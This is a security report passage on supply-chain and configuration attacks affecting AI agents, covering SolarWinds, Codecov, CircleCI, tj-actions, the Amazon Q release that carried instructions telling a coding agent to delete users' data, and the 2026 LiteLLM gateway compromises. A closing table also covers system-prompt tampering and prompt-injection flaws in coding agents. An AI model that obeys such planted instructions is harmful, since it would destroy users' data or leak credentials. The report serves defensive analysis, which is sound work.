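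Attacking a plant is harder than attacking an agent through its control panel, because the attack has to be fitted to the plant. Stuxnet's earlier version fitted Natanz so closely that a small change to the plant's layout could have made it useless, and Iran did change the number of centrifuges in its cascades. Every safety system is set up for its own process, so the attackers behind Triton would have needed to do much more work to use it on thousands of refineries. Langner objects that the tactics are general even when the code is not, but an intruder in an OpenClaw panel needs no engineering knowledge.

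Agents are easier to stop and repair than industrial plants. An emergency shutdown stopped production at part of the Petro Rabigh complex for more than a week. If the retailer switches off its complaints agent, customers wait longer for an answer, and staff with a clean copy of the system prompt can restore the agent in minutes. They can't as easily recover money or data that the agent has already sent to a thief.

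Industrial plants have no equivalent of an agent's model, which may refuse a harmful instruction or follow it badly, as Grok did. A plant's controller runs whatever program it has. The attacks on plants therefore show how much an intruder can do after capturing the controls, but they provide no evidence on whether capturing an agent's controls is easier than deceiving its model.

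## Build pipelines: from SolarWinds to Amazon Q

An intruder in a software company's release pipeline can reach every customer that installs the next update, whereas the intruders at Petro Rabigh could damage only one refinery. In July 2025 somebody used Amazon's pipeline to publish instructions for an AI coding agent to delete its users' data. By then attackers had been exploiting pipelines for years, and software companies had developed several defences.

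### How a change becomes a release

Programmers call the release pipeline a CI/CD pipeline, short for continuous integration and continuous delivery. Suppose the company that makes the retailer's agent software wants to correct how the software calculates refund deadlines. A programmer edits the source code, the human-readable text of the program, in a shared repository, and a colleague approves the edit. The pipeline does the rest automatically. It fetches the source, downloads components that other people wrote, and builds the program by turning all of this into files that a computer can run. It then tests the result, signs it and uploads it to where customers' machines look for updates.

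The pipeline has to hold credentials itself because nobody is there to type a password. Amazon's build service, CodeBuild, needs credentials for a customer's repository to read the code and start a build after each change (AWS, 2025). Depending on the permissions the customer grants, these credentials may also allow changes to the code. Other steps may need a key to sign or publish the finished program.

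The pipeline also runs code from many people, including everyone who wrote a component it downloads. AWS warns that code running in a build can access anything the build environment can. A single malicious component may therefore be able to read all the pipeline's credentials for other systems.

### Thompson's compiler

Reading a program's source code can't show that the program is safe if the tools that build it are corrupt. Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, made this argument in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). His example was a compiler, which translates source code into a program a computer can run. He altered the Unix compiler in two steps.

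Thompson first made the compiler recognise the login program, which checks users' passwords, and add a secret password that let him log in as anyone. The login program's source showed no sign of this, but anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen the trick. Because programmers build each new version of a compiler with the previous one, he added a second alteration, which recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both alterations into the new copy. After building and installing this version once, he could delete both alterations from the source, and every new compiler built with it would still contain them.

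Thompson concluded that checking source code, however thoroughly, could not protect anyone from untrusted code, and that he could have carried out his attack through any other program-handling tool instead of the compiler. A CI/CD pipeline consists of such tools. He suggested asking whether one trusts the people who wrote the software, which is hard for a company whose programs contain components by hundreds of strangers. A reader's note in an annotated edition of Thompson's lecture mentions a later countermeasure, which checks the suspect compiler with a second, unrelated one. The check can still fail if both compilers contain the same trick.

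### SolarWinds: malicious code in a monitoring product

SolarWinds makes Orion, software that organisations use to monitor and manage their networks. In 2020 intruders put malicious code into Orion's official updates. The US government later identified the intruders as Russia's foreign intelligence service.

SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* reports that the intruders never changed the company's source code repository. They planted a program in the build environment that inserted malicious code into Orion during the build. The program did not copy itself into new tools as Thompson's did, but in both cases reading every line of the product's source would not have revealed the malicious code.

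The intruders had access to SolarWinds' systems from about January 2019 and tested in October 2019 whether they could insert code into a build. According to SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, they made the first real insertion on 20 February 2020 and removed their code from the build environment in June. A security firm found evidence of the attack in November, and SolarWinds learned of it on 12 December, almost ten months after the first real insertion. The company may have missed an earlier warning when it investigated suspicious activity at one customer, together with that customer and two outside security firms, and did not find the cause.

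SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a bad update but that the intruders actually compromised fewer than 100, according to a January 2022 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. Nine federal agencies were among the victims. The attack's reach is usually given as 18,000 customers. GAO's earlier *Cybersecurity* (2021), which is shorter and less careful, used the same figure for how many received the compromised software, also as an estimate.

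SolarWinds says the numbers differ because the larger one counts downloads. Some customers never installed what they downloaded, and others ran Orion on servers with no internet connection. On the remaining machines, the code lay dormant for about two weeks, then sent information to the intruders, who chose which victims to pursue. SolarWinds has an interest in the smaller number, but says it matches estimates from the government and other researchers. GAO says the intruders were mainly spying but could have used the same access for something far more destructive.

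Orion is oversight tooling, meaning software that monitors, checks, approves or stops other systems. Such software needs access to much of a network, and staff expect it to contact many machines. Both the access and the expectation are useful to an intruder. Attackers later compromised another oversight tool, the security scanner Trivy.

### Codecov and CircleCI: stolen secrets

In 2021, an intruder stole credentials from the pipelines of Codecov's customers by altering a script that the pipelines downloaded from Codecov. The script sent test results to Codecov, whose product reports how much of a program its tests cover. Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021) explains that the company had accidentally left a key in a public software package. The key let the intruder replace the script where Codecov stored it for download, so the change never passed through the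 repository or any review. The altered script sent the credentials in each pipeline to the intruder's server.

CISA's *Codecov Releases New Detections for Supply Chain Compromise* (2021) gives the same dates as Codecov. The alterations to the script began on 31 January, and Codecov discovered them on 1 April and told customers on 15 April. Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021) counts 108 separate periods when the altered script was in place, so a customer who inspected the script once might have seen a clean copy.

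A customer discovered the change by computing the script's hash, which did not match the one Codecov had published. Codecov had always offered this check but admitted that it had not properly documented how to use it.

Codecov did not say in its notices how many customers were affected, but one was HashiCorp, which makes widely used tools for managing cloud servers. The altered script had exposed the private key HashiCorp used to sign its releases. HashiCorp (2021) found no sign that anyone had misused the key or changed its software. It still had to revoke the key, re-sign its existing releases and publish new versions of a product that checked signatures automatically.

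CircleCI runs pipelines for other companies and therefore stores their secrets. SiliconANGLE's *DevOps platform CircleCI warns users about security breach* (2023) reports that it had more than a million users. CircleCI (2023) reports that malware infected an engineer's laptop on 16 December 2022 and took over a session in which the engineer had already passed two-factor authentication. On 22 December the intruder copied customers' credentials. CircleCI had encrypted them, but the intruder also took the encryption keys from a running program. A week later, a customer was again the first to notice.

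On 4 January 2023 CircleCI told its customers to replace every secret they had stored with it (Zuber, 2023, *CircleCI security alert*). This was slow. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Incident on 2023-01-05* (2023) records a repair time of 673 hours, or four weeks, of elapsed time, not labour. HashiCorp (2023) replaced signing keys for the second time in two years and found no intrusion either time.

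When CircleCI published its report, fewer than five customers had told it that intruders had used their stolen credentials. CircleCI said it could not know the true number, because a thief would use the credentials on other companies' systems. Customers therefore had to replace their secrets without knowing whether anyone had misused them.

### tj-actions: one component in 23,000 projects

GitHub, where many programmers keep their repositories, lets people share ready-made steps for pipelines. One such step, tj-actions/changed-files, lists the files that a change affects. On 14 March 2025 an attacker altered it to print a pipeline's secrets in the pipeline's log, which anyone could read if the project was public.

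*Harden-Runner detection* (Sharma, 2025) explains that even projects that had not updated received the bad code because projects normally request such a component by a version label, which whoever controls the component can move. The attacker had stolen a credential from an automated account that helped maintain the component, and used it to point most of the existing labels at the malicious version.

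Sharma works for StepSecurity, which sells a monitoring tool for pipelines. The tool flagged a connection to an unexpected address. Sharma says the attack began at about 4 p.m. UTC and the firm confirmed it at 5 p.m. GitHub removed the component 22 hours after the attack began and restored a clean copy that evening. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025) told users to check the longer period from 12 to 15 March and to treat any secret they found in their logs as stolen.

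GitHub's advisory, available as OSV's *GHSA-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3* (2025), gives the reach as over 23,000 repositories, which is the number that used the component. SC Media's *GitHub Action attack initially set sights on Coinbase* reports that the security firm Endor Labs found only 218 repositories leaking secrets, under 1% of them. Many of the others probably didn't run their pipelines during those 22 hours or kept their logs private.

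The final stage lasted less than a day, but *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* (2025), by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, traces the first steps to November 2024. The attackers stole a token from SpotBugs, a tool that looks for errors in code, and used it to get into reviewdog, a project that shared a maintainer with SpotBugs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Tj-actions Supply Chain Attack Traced Back to Single GitHub Token Compromise* attributes the rest of the attack to that theft, but CISA says only that the reviewdog compromise "potentially enabled" the one at tj-actions. The attackers first targeted the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and altered the labels for everyone after Coinbase had stopped them.

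### Amazon Q: destructive instructions in an official release

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant that many programmers use through a VS Code extension. The extension's source code is public, and outsiders can propose changes to it. Amazon's pipeline automatically built at least some of those proposals to test them.

AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the compromise to a repository credential in the build settings that had overly broad permissions. An outsider proposed a change containing code that obtained the credential when the pipeline built it. The credential allowed writing to the repository, so the outsider could then add malicious code directly, and the pipeline included that code in the next release. This was a failure of least privilege, since a read-only credential would have been of little use when the code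 was already public.

The malicious code contained instructions for the agent to delete users' data. mbgsec's *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025) dates the release, version 1.84.0, to 17 July. Security researchers reported the malicious code to Amazon on 23 July, and a clean version followed the next day. AWS inspected the code and concluded that the outsider's syntax error had kept it from running and from changing anything on customers' systems.

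The outsider gave 404 Media a different account, which SC Media repeats, saying the code was "designed to be defective" as a warning, to see whether Amazon would publicly admit to bad security. Both accounts can be true, since the error could have been deliberate. In either case, users' safety depended on a defect in the attacker's code, and none of Amazon's protections stopped the release.

Nobody knows whether the model would have followed the instruction to delete everything. The instruction is plainly harmful, and a well-trained model might refuse it even when it comes from the agent's own software. But the defenders were lucky that the attacker relied on the model, because somebody who can add code to an official release can delete files with ordinary code, as the malware at the Polish power plants tried to do. A more resistant model would have helped against the method this attacker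 chose, but not against someone who used the same access to add ordinary destructive code.

Amazon's first notice, on 23 July, referred to a code change that someone had "attempted". Two days later, AWS confirmed in a revised bulletin that the malicious code had gone out to customers. In *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool*, McLaughlin criticised the delay.

The repair was also incomplete. In July, AWS made it harder for a build to read credentials from memory and advised companies not to build strangers' proposals automatically. Companies could do this with a filter that let only trusted people's changes start a build. The security firm Wiz then found that such filters were too loose on some of Amazon's own repositories, so an outsider could pass for a trusted person. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) lists four affected repositories.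 TechRadar's *Critical AWS supply chain vulnerability could have let hackers take over key GitHub repositories* reports that Wiz spotted the flaw in August 2025, that AWS fixed it within 48 hours and that nobody had abused it.

### Who noticed, and how late

| Case | What the intruder did | Time until someone noticed | Possible reach | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Added code during the build | About nine months | Up to 18,000 customers | Fewer than 100 customers compromised |
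| Codecov, 2021 | Replaced a script after release | Two months | Not published | Customers' credentials stolen |
| CircleCI, 2022–23 | Copied stored secrets | One week | Every customer with stored secrets | Fewer than five reports of misuse |
| tj-actions, 2025 | Moved version labels to bad code | About an hour | Over 23,000 repositories | 218 repositories leaked secrets |
| Amazon Q, 2025 | Added code to the repository | Six days | Everyone who installed version 1.84.0 | None |

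In all five cases, someone outside the company or project raised the alarm. This suggests that customers should not count on the supplier to notice an attack first. Suppliers may still catch some intruders, since attacks that a company stops early seldom become famous.

The cases also show that the cost of an attack is only loosely related to its reach. In the invented attack tree for the retailer's agent, attacking the release pipeline had a cost of 25 and attacking the model a cost of 40. SolarWinds' intruders spent over a year inside the company before they inserted their code, while the attack on Amazon required only an ordinary account and one proposed change. A realistic figure for the pipeline might be several hundred for one supplier and almost nothing for another, and the retailer would struggle to tell which kind of supplier it had.

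### Pinning components to an exact version

A project can request a component by its hash instead of its label, which programmers call pinning. If anyone changes the component, its hash no longer matches. Projects that had pinned tj-actions before 14 March kept running the harmless version while the labels pointed to the malicious one. Sharma recommends pinning for this reason.

Pinning ensures that a project gets the same component it originally chose, but that component may be malicious. A project that pinned tj-actions during the attack would have locked in the malicious version. According to OSV, such projects had to correct the reference themselves, whereas those that used labels got the clean version automatically. A pinned component may also download others that its author did not pin.

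A pinned project also doesn't receive security fixes until somebody updates the reference. Waiting two weeks before installing any new version would have avoided both the bad tj-actions code and Amazon Q 1.84.0, because others found the problems within that time. The delay would not have stopped the SolarWinds intruders, who stayed hidden for months, and it would leave known flaws unpatched for two more weeks.

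### Credentials that expire

Most of the stolen secrets in these cases were long-lived, so they worked until somebody cancelled them. CircleCI now advises customers to use short-lived tokens where they can. At the start of each run, the pipeline proves its identity to the system it needs to access and receives a token that expires soon afterwards, so it doesn't need to store a long-lived secret.

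The intruder at CircleCI stole customers' secrets 13 days before the customers heard about it. Tokens that lasted only one hour would have expired within an hour of the theft. Customers would also have had far fewer secrets to replace, which matters because replacing them can take a government department four weeks.

An expiry time limits how long a thief can use a token but doesn't show that the person using it is entitled to. In the tj-actions and Amazon attacks, the malicious code ran inside a live build, where a short-lived token is still valid. A program can easily add code to a repository within an hour. Restricting what the token can do helps more against this kind of attack.

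### Isolated and repeated builds

Builds of strangers' code changes should run where there are no valuable credentials to steal, which is the main lesson AWS drew from the Amazon Q case. Isolation keeps one build from interfering with another if the barrier holds, but the code in either build may still be harmful.

SolarWinds went further and now builds its software in three separate environments, each with its own credentials, and compares the results. An intruder has to corrupt all three in the same way to avoid detection. If each environment independently had a 5% chance of compromise in a year, the chance for all three would be

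0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or one in 8,000.

The percentage is invented, and the environments are not fully independent if the same few engineers administer them all. A match also proves only that the three environments built the same output from the same source. Malicious code in the repository, as at Amazon, would produce three identical malicious builds, and so would a compiler like Thompson's if all three environments used it.

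### Signed records of how software was built

A build record, or provenance, states which source code and which build system produced a file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a public framework that grades such records. SLSA's *Build* track has three levels above zero:

| Level | What the maker provides | What it is meant to prevent | The nearest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the software was built | Mistakes | None of the five |
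| 2 | A signed record from a hosted build service | Tampering after the build | Codecov |
| 3 | The same, from a build service hardened against intruders | Tampering during the build | SolarWinds |

A customer who required a level 2 record would have rejected Codecov's altered script, because no build had produced it. That requirement would not have stopped the bad Orion updates, because SolarWinds' build system did produce them and its record would have been genuine. Level 3 is meant to close this gap, but it depends on how well the operator has hardened the build service, which few customers can inspect.

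None of SLSA's three levels would have caught the Amazon Q release. A perfect record would have correctly shown that Amazon's pipeline built version 1.84.0 from Amazon's repository. The fault was in the source code, which SLSA version 1.0 left out and version 1.2 brought back as a separate track.

A signature on a record proves that somebody with the key signed it and that nobody has changed it since. But the key can be stolen, as the Codecov attack showed when it exposed HashiCorp's signing key through a pipeline. The 2026 compromises of the AI gateway LiteLLM show other limits of signing. Records and signatures also help only customers who check them. Codecov's published hash was available throughout the two-month attack, and the company learned of the mismatch from a single customer.

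For an AI agent, a build record leaves out anything that the pipeline did not build, such as the system prompts in Lilli's database.

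## LiteLLM: an AI gateway compromised twice in 2026

In March 2026, attackers stole a credential from the release pipeline of LiteLLM, a widely used AI gateway, and published two malicious versions of the software. The developers rebuilt the pipeline with isolated builds, short-lived credentials and signatures, the kinds of defence other software companies had adopted after earlier attacks. In October, an attacker used the new pipeline to build, sign and publish a third malicious version.

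### What a gateway holds

*LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes LiteLLM as open-source software that many teams run themselves. It provides a single interface to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, with budgets and logging.

Suppose the retailer has thirty agents that use models from three providers. Without a gateway, the retailer might store a key for each provider in each agent's settings, which makes ninety copies to protect. A gateway stores the three providers' keys and gives each agent a key that works only at the gateway. If one agent's key leaks, staff can cancel it without affecting the other twenty-nine. The gateway can also log each agent's requests and what each answer cost, and refuse requests from an agent that has spent its monthly budget. It can run content checks, often called guardrails, that block, for example, messages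 containing card numbers.

Keeping provider keys in the gateway is usually safer than scattering ninety copies. However, NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* points out that a break-in there exposes a company's accounts with every provider, not just one. A thief can also use the stolen keys directly with the providers, bypassing the gateway's budgets and content checks.

A gateway has to read every request, and it often rewrites requests to suit the provider. LiteLLM reports that in July 2026 two versions of its software mistakenly moved system instructions within requests that Claude Code sent through Amazon's Bedrock service. The answers stayed correct, but the provider could no longer reuse its earlier processing of the same text, and some teams' daily spending doubled or tripled. The drop in reuse and the higher bills were the only symptoms, and the repair took six days. Someone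 who controlled a gateway could change what the instructions say, and a small change might not affect the bill.

### March: the scanner that leaked the publishing credential

The March attack began with Trivy, Aqua Security's scanner for known software flaws, which many release pipelines run automatically. Aqua Security had not fully replaced its credentials, which left a criminal group called TeamPCP with access. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that on 19 March the group used one of the company's automated accounts to publish an altered version of Trivy. The group also redirected 75 of the 76 version labels for Trivy's ready-made pipeline step, exploiting the same weakness that attackers had used against tj-actions a year earlier.

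LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy as a safety check. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name three faults that allowed the compromise. The pipeline didn't pin Trivy to a known version, so it ran the altered version. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, so Trivy could read credentials meant for other steps. The credentials for publishing LiteLLM were long-lived, so they still worked when the attackers used them later.

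On 24 March the attackers used a stolen credential to upload versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Both versions collected passwords, cloud keys and other credentials from the machines that installed them. The attackers bypassed the pipeline and did not change LiteLLM's public source code, so reading it would not have revealed the attack, as with SolarWinds.

A programming error exposed the malware. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that the malware kept starting new copies of itself until one user's machine ran out of memory. The user traced the crash to LiteLLM and published his findings. According to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, the attackers then flooded the public discussion of the problem with spam and used stolen maintainer accounts to close it. As with Amazon Q, a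 fault in the attacker's code protected users, and better-written malware might have stayed up for much longer.

The altered scanner had other victims besides LiteLLM. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces malicious releases of another package, telnyx, to the same exposure. Investigators have also linked a breach at the European Commission to Trivy. Anyone who ran the altered scanner could lose credentials, even if they had never used LiteLLM. Australian police have since charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP.

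### Why the official Docker image escaped

Many companies install LiteLLM as a Docker image, a bundle that contains a program and everything it needs to run. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that the official image didn't use the malicious packages on PyPI, and that its build downloaded fixed versions of its components. Customers who ran that image were therefore safe in March.

Companies that built their own images were exposed if their build instructions installed the newest LiteLLM from PyPI. Some companies that had never chosen LiteLLM were also exposed, because other agent software installs it as a component. These companies might not know they have a copy to check.

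### How long, and how many

LiteLLM wrote that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. Integrity360 reports that PyPI's quarantine blocked further downloads from 13:38 UTC, about three hours after the upload. PyPI gives that interval as 2 hours 32 minutes.

The 40 minutes can't be right if the other times are even roughly correct. They would have ended at 11:19, half an hour before the time Integrity360 gives for the discovery. The number of downloads also rules the figure out. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions and estimates that people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. In 40 minutes that makes

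40 × 1,700 = 68,000 installations,

far fewer than the number of malicious downloads alone. In 152 minutes it makes about 258,000, of which 119,000 is 46%. PyPI concludes that between 40% and 50% of installations were asking for the newest version without pinning. PyPI carried out the quarantine, so its figure is the one to use. LiteLLM's advice was more cautious than its own estimate, since it told anyone who had installed the software before 16:00 that they might be affected.

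As with SolarWinds, the number of downloads overstates the number of victims, especially since one company's pipeline may download the same package hundreds of times a day. Estimates in August put the number of affected organisations at over 2,000, or about 60 downloads each. That ratio is plausible for automated systems, but it doesn't confirm the estimate. More organisations would also have installed the package than had their stolen credentials used.

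### What LiteLLM rebuilt

LiteLLM paused its releases and resumed them on 30 March with a new pipeline. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* lists improvements that correspond closely to the faults found in March. Security scans now ran in their own environment, and a separate repository handled releases. The pipeline published to PyPI with short-lived credentials. It also signed Docker images so that users could check where they came from.

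The company also worked on the gateway itself. Auditors and outside researchers found several serious flaws, including an SQL injection in the code that checks users' keys, the same class of flaw that CodeWall had reported in Lilli. In *August Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaffer report 79 security fixes in one month, 23 of them to protect credentials and other private data, and announce a new director of security.

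Because this was a serious effort, the October attack is better evidence about the defences than a second compromise of a careless company would be.

### October: a key that nobody cancelled

At about 11:40 UTC on 21 October, LiteLLM's pipeline published version 1.107.0, which stole credentials and installed a back door. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a mistake on 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to a tool the company used to run its own AI agents. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the keys that needed cancelling, but they never cancelled the master key, and an attacker used it on 10 October.

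The tool was an experimental orchestration console whose agents proposed changes to code on GitHub. It needed a GitHub credential to do this, but the one it held belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation and carried all of the owner's powers, far more than an agent needs to propose changes. If the credential had been narrower, the leaked key would have given the attacker limited access to an experiment rather than control of every repository. The attacker did not have to deceive the agents or the models behind them.

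An owner's credential made most of the March improvements irrelevant:

| Protection added after March | What it would have prevented in March | Why it did not stop the October release |
|---|---|---|
| Separate environments for scans and releases | A scanner reading the publishing credentials | The attacker could control the release repository directly |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | Use of a stolen credential days later | The pipeline obtained a valid credential and published the release itself |
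| Pinned components | The altered Trivy running in the pipeline | The attacker did not get in through an altered component |
| Signed Docker images | Nothing, since the official images were safe | The pipeline signed the malicious images |

LiteLLM also normally required each release to be approved from a special account tied to a physical device in its office. This might have helped, because a remote attacker could not have used that account. But the company had relaxed the rule that same week so that it could publish fixes more often. Any two engineers could then start and approve a release, and the attacker had stolen two engineers' credentials.

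Petro Rabigh's staff had similarly left the key switches on some safety controllers in the position that allowed changes. Such locks also share a weakness. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the attacker could have used the owner's credential to relax or remove the approval rule anyway. They believe the attacker used the engineers' credentials to avoid conspicuous entries in the audit log. If so, the physical device would have made the attack easier to notice but might not have prevented it. Such a lock works better if repository owners can't open it with the same account.

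LiteLLM wrote on the day of the attack that the intruder had to overcome "multiple independent security controls". The later report gives reason to doubt that the controls were independent. The owner's credential led to the engineers' credentials, so requiring two people's approval made the attack only a little harder. A second approver makes an attack much harder only if deceiving that person or stealing their credentials takes separate work.

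### What the attacker wanted

The security firm Wiz estimates that version 1.107.0 had about 49,000 downloads, according to Martin (2026) in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Wiz says this fits LLMjacking, in which thieves run AI services on other people's accounts at the owners' expense. The intruder in LiteLLM's own systems also looked mainly for keys to model providers.

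| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| Publisher | The attackers, with a stolen credential | LiteLLM's pipeline, under the attacker's control |
| Time on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | About 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Downloads from PyPI | Over 119,000 | About 49,000 |
| Official Docker images | Safe | Malicious for up to 2 hours 40 minutes |

This time the official images were affected too, because the compromised pipeline had built them. Cornelißen notes that the labels "latest" and "main-stable" both pointed to the malicious image, so a customer who had chosen the stable version could have received it. LiteLLM took almost an hour longer to remove the images than the PyPI package because it had to wake the people with access to the image store. Its private version for enterprise customers was not affected.

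By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the October release. Victims may not know they were breached, or may prefer not to disclose it. For example, a company has little reason to announce an unexpected cloud bill.

Both attacks are strong evidence that criminals consider this layer worth attacking, but weaker evidence that they attack it to control agents. The attackers wanted the keys in the gateway more than its power over agents. Neither is known to have changed a system prompt or redirected anyone's agent, although the October back door could have let them try.

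### What a valid signature proved

LiteLLM had introduced signatures for its releases. In March, Dholakia and Jaff wrote that users would be able to verify that a release came from the company, and would be safe even if thieves published a malicious version with stolen credentials. Signatures do protect against that kind of attack, as long as the thieves don't also have the signing key and users check the signatures.

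A customer who checked the malicious image in October would have found a valid signature, because LiteLLM's pipeline had signed the image and nobody had changed it since. The signature did not show that anyone at LiteLLM had intended to release the image, or that its code was harmless. Checking could even have done some harm, by reassuring a customer who might otherwise have waited a day before using it.

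According to Jensen and Wang, the attacker had made the pipeline take its code from a different repository. A build record that named the source repository would have exposed the change to a customer who knew which one to expect. In the spring, LiteLLM had planned to add such records under the SLSA framework. But an attacker with an owner's powers could probably have put the malicious code in the usual repository instead, and the record would then have looked normal.

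LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October. Customers had to decide whether the new key was really LiteLLM's when the old one had just been used to sign malware. GitHub did not show the change of key as verified until 30 October, when LiteLLM also published the new key's fingerprint.

In November the company stopped using a stored signing key, so intruders no longer have a long-lived key to steal. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) show that customers now check that a particular release process on GitHub produced the image. This check would probably not have exposed version 1.107.0, because that version came from the genuine release process.

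### Other changes after October

During the investigation, LiteLLM removed all but one member from its GitHub organisation and began cancelling every credential for its internal systems and suppliers. This sweeping approach makes sense given how the attack began. Aqua Security and LiteLLM both knew they had credentials to replace, and both missed some. *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys* (Heaton, 2026) describes a third case from the same month. Zeabur, a hosting platform, replaced its credentials after a breach in August but overlooked administrators' tokens that never expired. In October an attacker used leaked internal credentials to read about 3.2 million customer settings, and Zeabur is now closing down.

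This keeps happening because small chances of error add up over many credentials. If a hypothetical company has 200 credentials to replace and an independent 1% chance of missing each one, the chance that it misses at least one is about 87%. This suggests that a careful list is not enough. After a replacement, someone should try each old credential to confirm that it no longer works. LiteLLM had the list in May, and this test would have found the surviving key in minutes.

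LiteLLM also now gives some organisations private fixes for its most severe flaws before releasing them to everyone. Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) argue in *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* that attackers with AI agents can study a public security fix and exploit the flaw before users have updated. The security firm Trail of Bits, which also audited OpenClaw, has since examined LiteLLM's code, and the worst flaws it found will be fixed through this private channel. The policy protects organisations with early access but leaves everyone else unknowingly exposed for longer, although an immediate public fix might have put them in more danger.

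The argument for updating quickly conflicts with PyPI's recommendation that users set their tools to ignore any package published in the past three days. That delay would have kept out all three malicious versions of LiteLLM, because PyPI blocked each of them within hours. PyPI suggests exempting security fixes from the delay, which is a reasonable compromise as long as users can identify those fixes without relying on the publisher's word.

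### A safeguard that leaked keys without an attacker

On 18 March, the day before the attack on Trivy, LiteLLM reported a leak caused by how it logged guardrail results, not by an intruder. Companies can write their own guardrails for the gateway, and some of these returned the whole request along with their result. LiteLLM logged everything they returned. Because a request includes the key that authorises it, the logs could contain working keys in plain text.

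Administrators could see these keys in the gateway's spending records. The keys could also reach separate monitoring systems, where anyone with access to the monitoring data, which may be a much larger group, could read them. A company might let a junior analyst read the logs to study costs, assuming that reading them is harmless, and so enable the analyst to act as any agent whose key appeared there.

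LiteLLM rated the fault as high severity and listed its duration as unknown. It has fixed the software, but the fix does not remove keys from logs that a company has already stored or from backups of those logs, so a company that used such a guardrail would also need to replace the keys. Nobody has reported misuse, but it would be hard to detect because a request made with a copied key looks like an ordinary one.

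The guardrail checked the content of messages, as intended. A more resistant model would not have prevented the leak, and the leak would not have happened at a company that had never installed the guardrail. This is a reason to limit what content checks return and what the gateway stores, but not to stop using the checks.

Hiding keys from logs can also cause failures. In August, LiteLLM's developers passed the gateway's records of failed requests through an existing routine that masks credentials. The routine mishandled records that referred to themselves, so the copies roughly doubled in size with each retry. In September, one customer's gateways ran out of memory dozens of times over three days, and thousands of requests failed. The fault appeared only when a model provider and a supporting database failed at the same time. LiteLLM had already fixed it in a newer version, but not in the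 one the customer was running.

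## What the cases share, where they differ and which protections fit

The eight cases differ most in who could make the change and how far it could spread.

| Case | What someone changed, or could have changed | Who could do it | Need to deceive the model? | Reach of one change | Harm | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | System prompt | xAI staff | No | Every user of the public bot on X | Real: false and hateful posts | Mostly users |
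| Lilli | System prompts, probably | Anyone on the internet | No | Tens of thousands of staff | Possible only | A security firm |
| OpenClaw | Settings, credentials and orders to the agent | Anyone on the internet, if the panel was open | Not with an open panel | One installation, though thousands were alike | Researchers got in; little evidence of criminal break-ins | A security tester |
| Dialogflow CX | A file controlling how agents' code ran | Anyone with permission to edit one agent | No | Customers of every agent with code blocks in the project | Possible only | A security firm |
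| Coding agents | Project settings and instruction files | Whoever wrote the project, or text that the agent read | In three of seven flaws | Everyone who opened the project | Mostly possible only; Haiou's advertising was real | Security firms and researchers |
| Industrial plants | Controllers' programs and operators' commands | Mostly state hackers | No model involved | One plant, or 225,000 electricity customers | Real: power cuts and shutdowns | Staff who saw the effects, and outside investigators |
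| Release pipelines | Updates, scripts and stored credentials | Outsiders, often with a stolen credential | Only for Amazon Q's destructive instruction | Up to 18,000 customers at SolarWinds | Real, except at Amazon | Customers and security researchers |
| LiteLLM | Official releases | Criminals with stolen credentials | No | Over 119,000 downloads in March | Real: stolen credentials | A user whose machine crashed, in March |

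Most of these attacks did not require deceiving a model, partly because attacks that only deceived a model fall outside this report's scope. The exceptions were the attacks on Copilot and DeepSeek Harness, and HiddenLayer's attack on OpenClaw. These began by deceiving a model and ended with changed settings or instructions, so a model more resistant to deception would also have protected the configuration.

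The access an attacker needed varied much more. Lilli's open interfaces and the least protected OpenClaw panels required no account, Dialogflow CX required permission to edit an agent, and the SolarWinds intruders spent over a year inside the company before they inserted their code. Attacks on the configuration layer therefore have no single level of difficulty, and a company with a well-protected console may still be exposed through a careless supplier.

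None of these cases is a confirmed example of an outsider secretly redirecting a company's own agent to change its advice or decisions. The edits to Grok came from inside xAI. CodeWall and Varonis stopped after showing what an intruder could have done, and LiteLLM's attackers wanted keys. Haiou comes closest, but its users had installed it themselves. One likely reason is that a thief can use or sell a stolen key at once, but needs some knowledge of the victim's business to profit from a slanted answer. Secret sabotage of an agent's advice remains plausible, but the evidence for credential theft is much stronger.

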